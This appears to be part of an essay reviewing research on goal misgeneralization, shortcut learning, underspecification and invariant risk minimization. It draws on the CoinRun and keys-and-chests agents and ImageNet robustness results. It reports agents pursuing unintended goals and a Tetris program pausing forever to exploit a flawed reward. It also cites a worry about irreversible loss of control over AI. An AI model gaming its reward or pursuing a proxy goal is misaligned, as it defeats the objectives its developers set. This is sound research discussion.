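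Geirhos and colleagues describe such cases as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction", which also describes the CoinRun agent well. The main example in their paragraph on agents is a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, which they class as exploiting a flawed reward. The paragraph has no case of an agent that received correct rewards and learned to pursue something else. Elsewhere, they list "Goal: loss function" among the influences on what a network learns, so "goal" again means what training minimizes.

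One of their stories shows why a wrong cue isn't the same as a wrong goal. Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint. They wanted the same reward whichever sense they used.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned the wrong goal. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed the ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen. It could still find keys and open chests, so the mistake is visible only over many moves.

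Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ: that it came from an "agent" pursuing some goal R, or from a "device", a policy with no goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is an average over possible goals,

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) p(R),

and p_device(τ) is a similar average over possible devices. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low in new conditions but p_agent is, on average, higher than p_device. They tested this in a small grid. When a policy went efficiently to where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. When a policy got stuck, the probability was about 0.07.

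This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to say in advance how likely each goal is. It would also reveal little about an image classifier, which produces one label instead of a path. Still, Geirhos and colleagues warn against crediting a model with a sophisticated ability when a simple correlation would explain its behaviour, and the calculation offers some protection against that mistake.

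### Underspecification

A shortcut is one of several rules that fit the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study what determines which of these rules a developer gets. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

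Their simplest example is an epidemic. In its early stages, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days people stay infectious on average. Early data reveal only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day, for instance, fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. But in the standard model they use, the share of people infected at the peak is

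1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is 30% in the first case and about 5% in the second. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which training started.

They found similar behaviour in large image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet identically except for the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger pretrained network with different seeds and starting values. The table gives each group's average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. The altered images are from the most severe level of ImageNet-C.

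| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, 95% of such ResNets would score between about 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary images, but between about 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

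D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the most accurate model for the training data has to use an unreliable feature. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that weren't visible in the image, so a model that ignored it would score lower in training. In an underspecified problem, the intended model would score just as well as the one that training returns.

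CoinRun is underspecified in this sense, as Langosco and colleagues note, because an agent that went to the coin would have earned the same reward in training. But retraining with new seeds and looking for disagreement between the agents might not reveal the problem, since Langosco and colleagues' agents made the same mistake across several seeds. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that retraining explores only some of the models that would fit.

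Contrastive evaluation, another test they describe, would work better. It changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Moving only the coin would be such a test. But they apply their tests to models that make predictions, whose mistakes don't affect their next inputs.

### Cows on grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* is about structural failures, such as a model recognizing cows by the grass they stand on. Its method, IRM, starts by keeping data from different environments separate instead of shuffling them together. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason not to rely on it.

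A numerical example in the paper shows why ordinary training would rely on such a link anyway. An input x₁ has variance σ². The output y equals x₁ plus noise that also has variance σ², and a second input x₂ equals y plus noise with variance 1. So x₁ is a cause of y and x₂ is an effect. The best prediction from both inputs is

(x₁ + σ²x₂) / (1 + σ²).

If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the weight on x₂ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. A model that used only x₁ would give it a weight of 1 in both. But its average squared error in the first environment would be 10, compared with 0.91 for the model that uses both inputs, so a model trained only to minimize error relies mostly on x₂. If x₂ came from a sensor that broke and always read one million, that model's predictions would be absurd.

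IRM minimizes total error across the training environments, using only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty that grows if a small change to the classifier would reduce the error in any one environment.

IRM wouldn't have helped with the original CoinRun levels, because the coin was by the wall in every training environment. It needs environments that differ in the right way, and possibly many of them. For linear models with d inputs, its guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where r is the number of independent features kept. With 10 inputs and one feature kept, it requires at least 20 environments, although two were often enough in practice.

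Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariant predictors might help agents learn the true cause of their reward, but the evidence from classifiers is not very encouraging. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method for training such predictors, did no better than plain training in DomainBed unless researchers tuned it on the test domain. Tamang and colleagues describe it as hard to optimize and often disappointing. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), a predictor that is invariant over whole distributions also may not be invariant on a finite sample.

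The CoinRun agents' reward estimates favoured the wall, but the agents moved through it. Langosco and colleagues warn that such a mismatch could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its reward estimates were right.

### Does the omission matter?

The omission is reasonable in most of these texts. The 2009 volume covers models that make predictions, and it appeared more than a decade before the term "goal misgeneralization". Langosco and colleagues find it difficult to separate goals from capabilities in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, they roughly equate capability with understanding how the environment works, and the goal with the reward. A cow classifier doesn't act on an environment, so describing its goal as "finding grass" adds little to saying that it relies on grass. Training it on more varied photographs would be a sensible remedy under either description.

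This defence is weaker for Tamang and colleagues' survey, which came out four years after the first version of Langosco and colleagues' paper. The survey discusses language models, self-driving cars and an agent that learns several tasks, so a paragraph on learned goals would have fitted easily.

Researchers also apply methods from this literature to agents. Trinh and colleagues, for example, used a standard anomaly detector on CoinRun. Geirhos and colleagues recommend domain randomization, which varies a simulation's settings at random during training, as a very successful way to prepare robots for the real world. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained with domain randomization could still pursue the wrong goal. CoinRun belongs to a set of games designed to encourage robust generalization. The variety in its levels taught agents to handle obstacles well, but not whether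 the goal was the coin or the wall. Someone who had learned only that variety helps wouldn't know which kind to add.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) connect shift, shortcuts and underspecification to the question of what objective a model has learned. They criticize the common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective function. They argue that models fall short because they have limited capacity, learn from imperfect data and stop training before reaching the best solution. They fear that this could eventually lead to an irreversible loss of control over AI, and call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems.

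But by Maier and colleagues' standard, a classifier that mislabels a single image fails to satisfy its objective. The category is therefore too broad to separate ordinary mistakes from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The game with keys and chests would be a better teaching example, because a student can see from the agent's moves that it is competent and what it is trying to collect.
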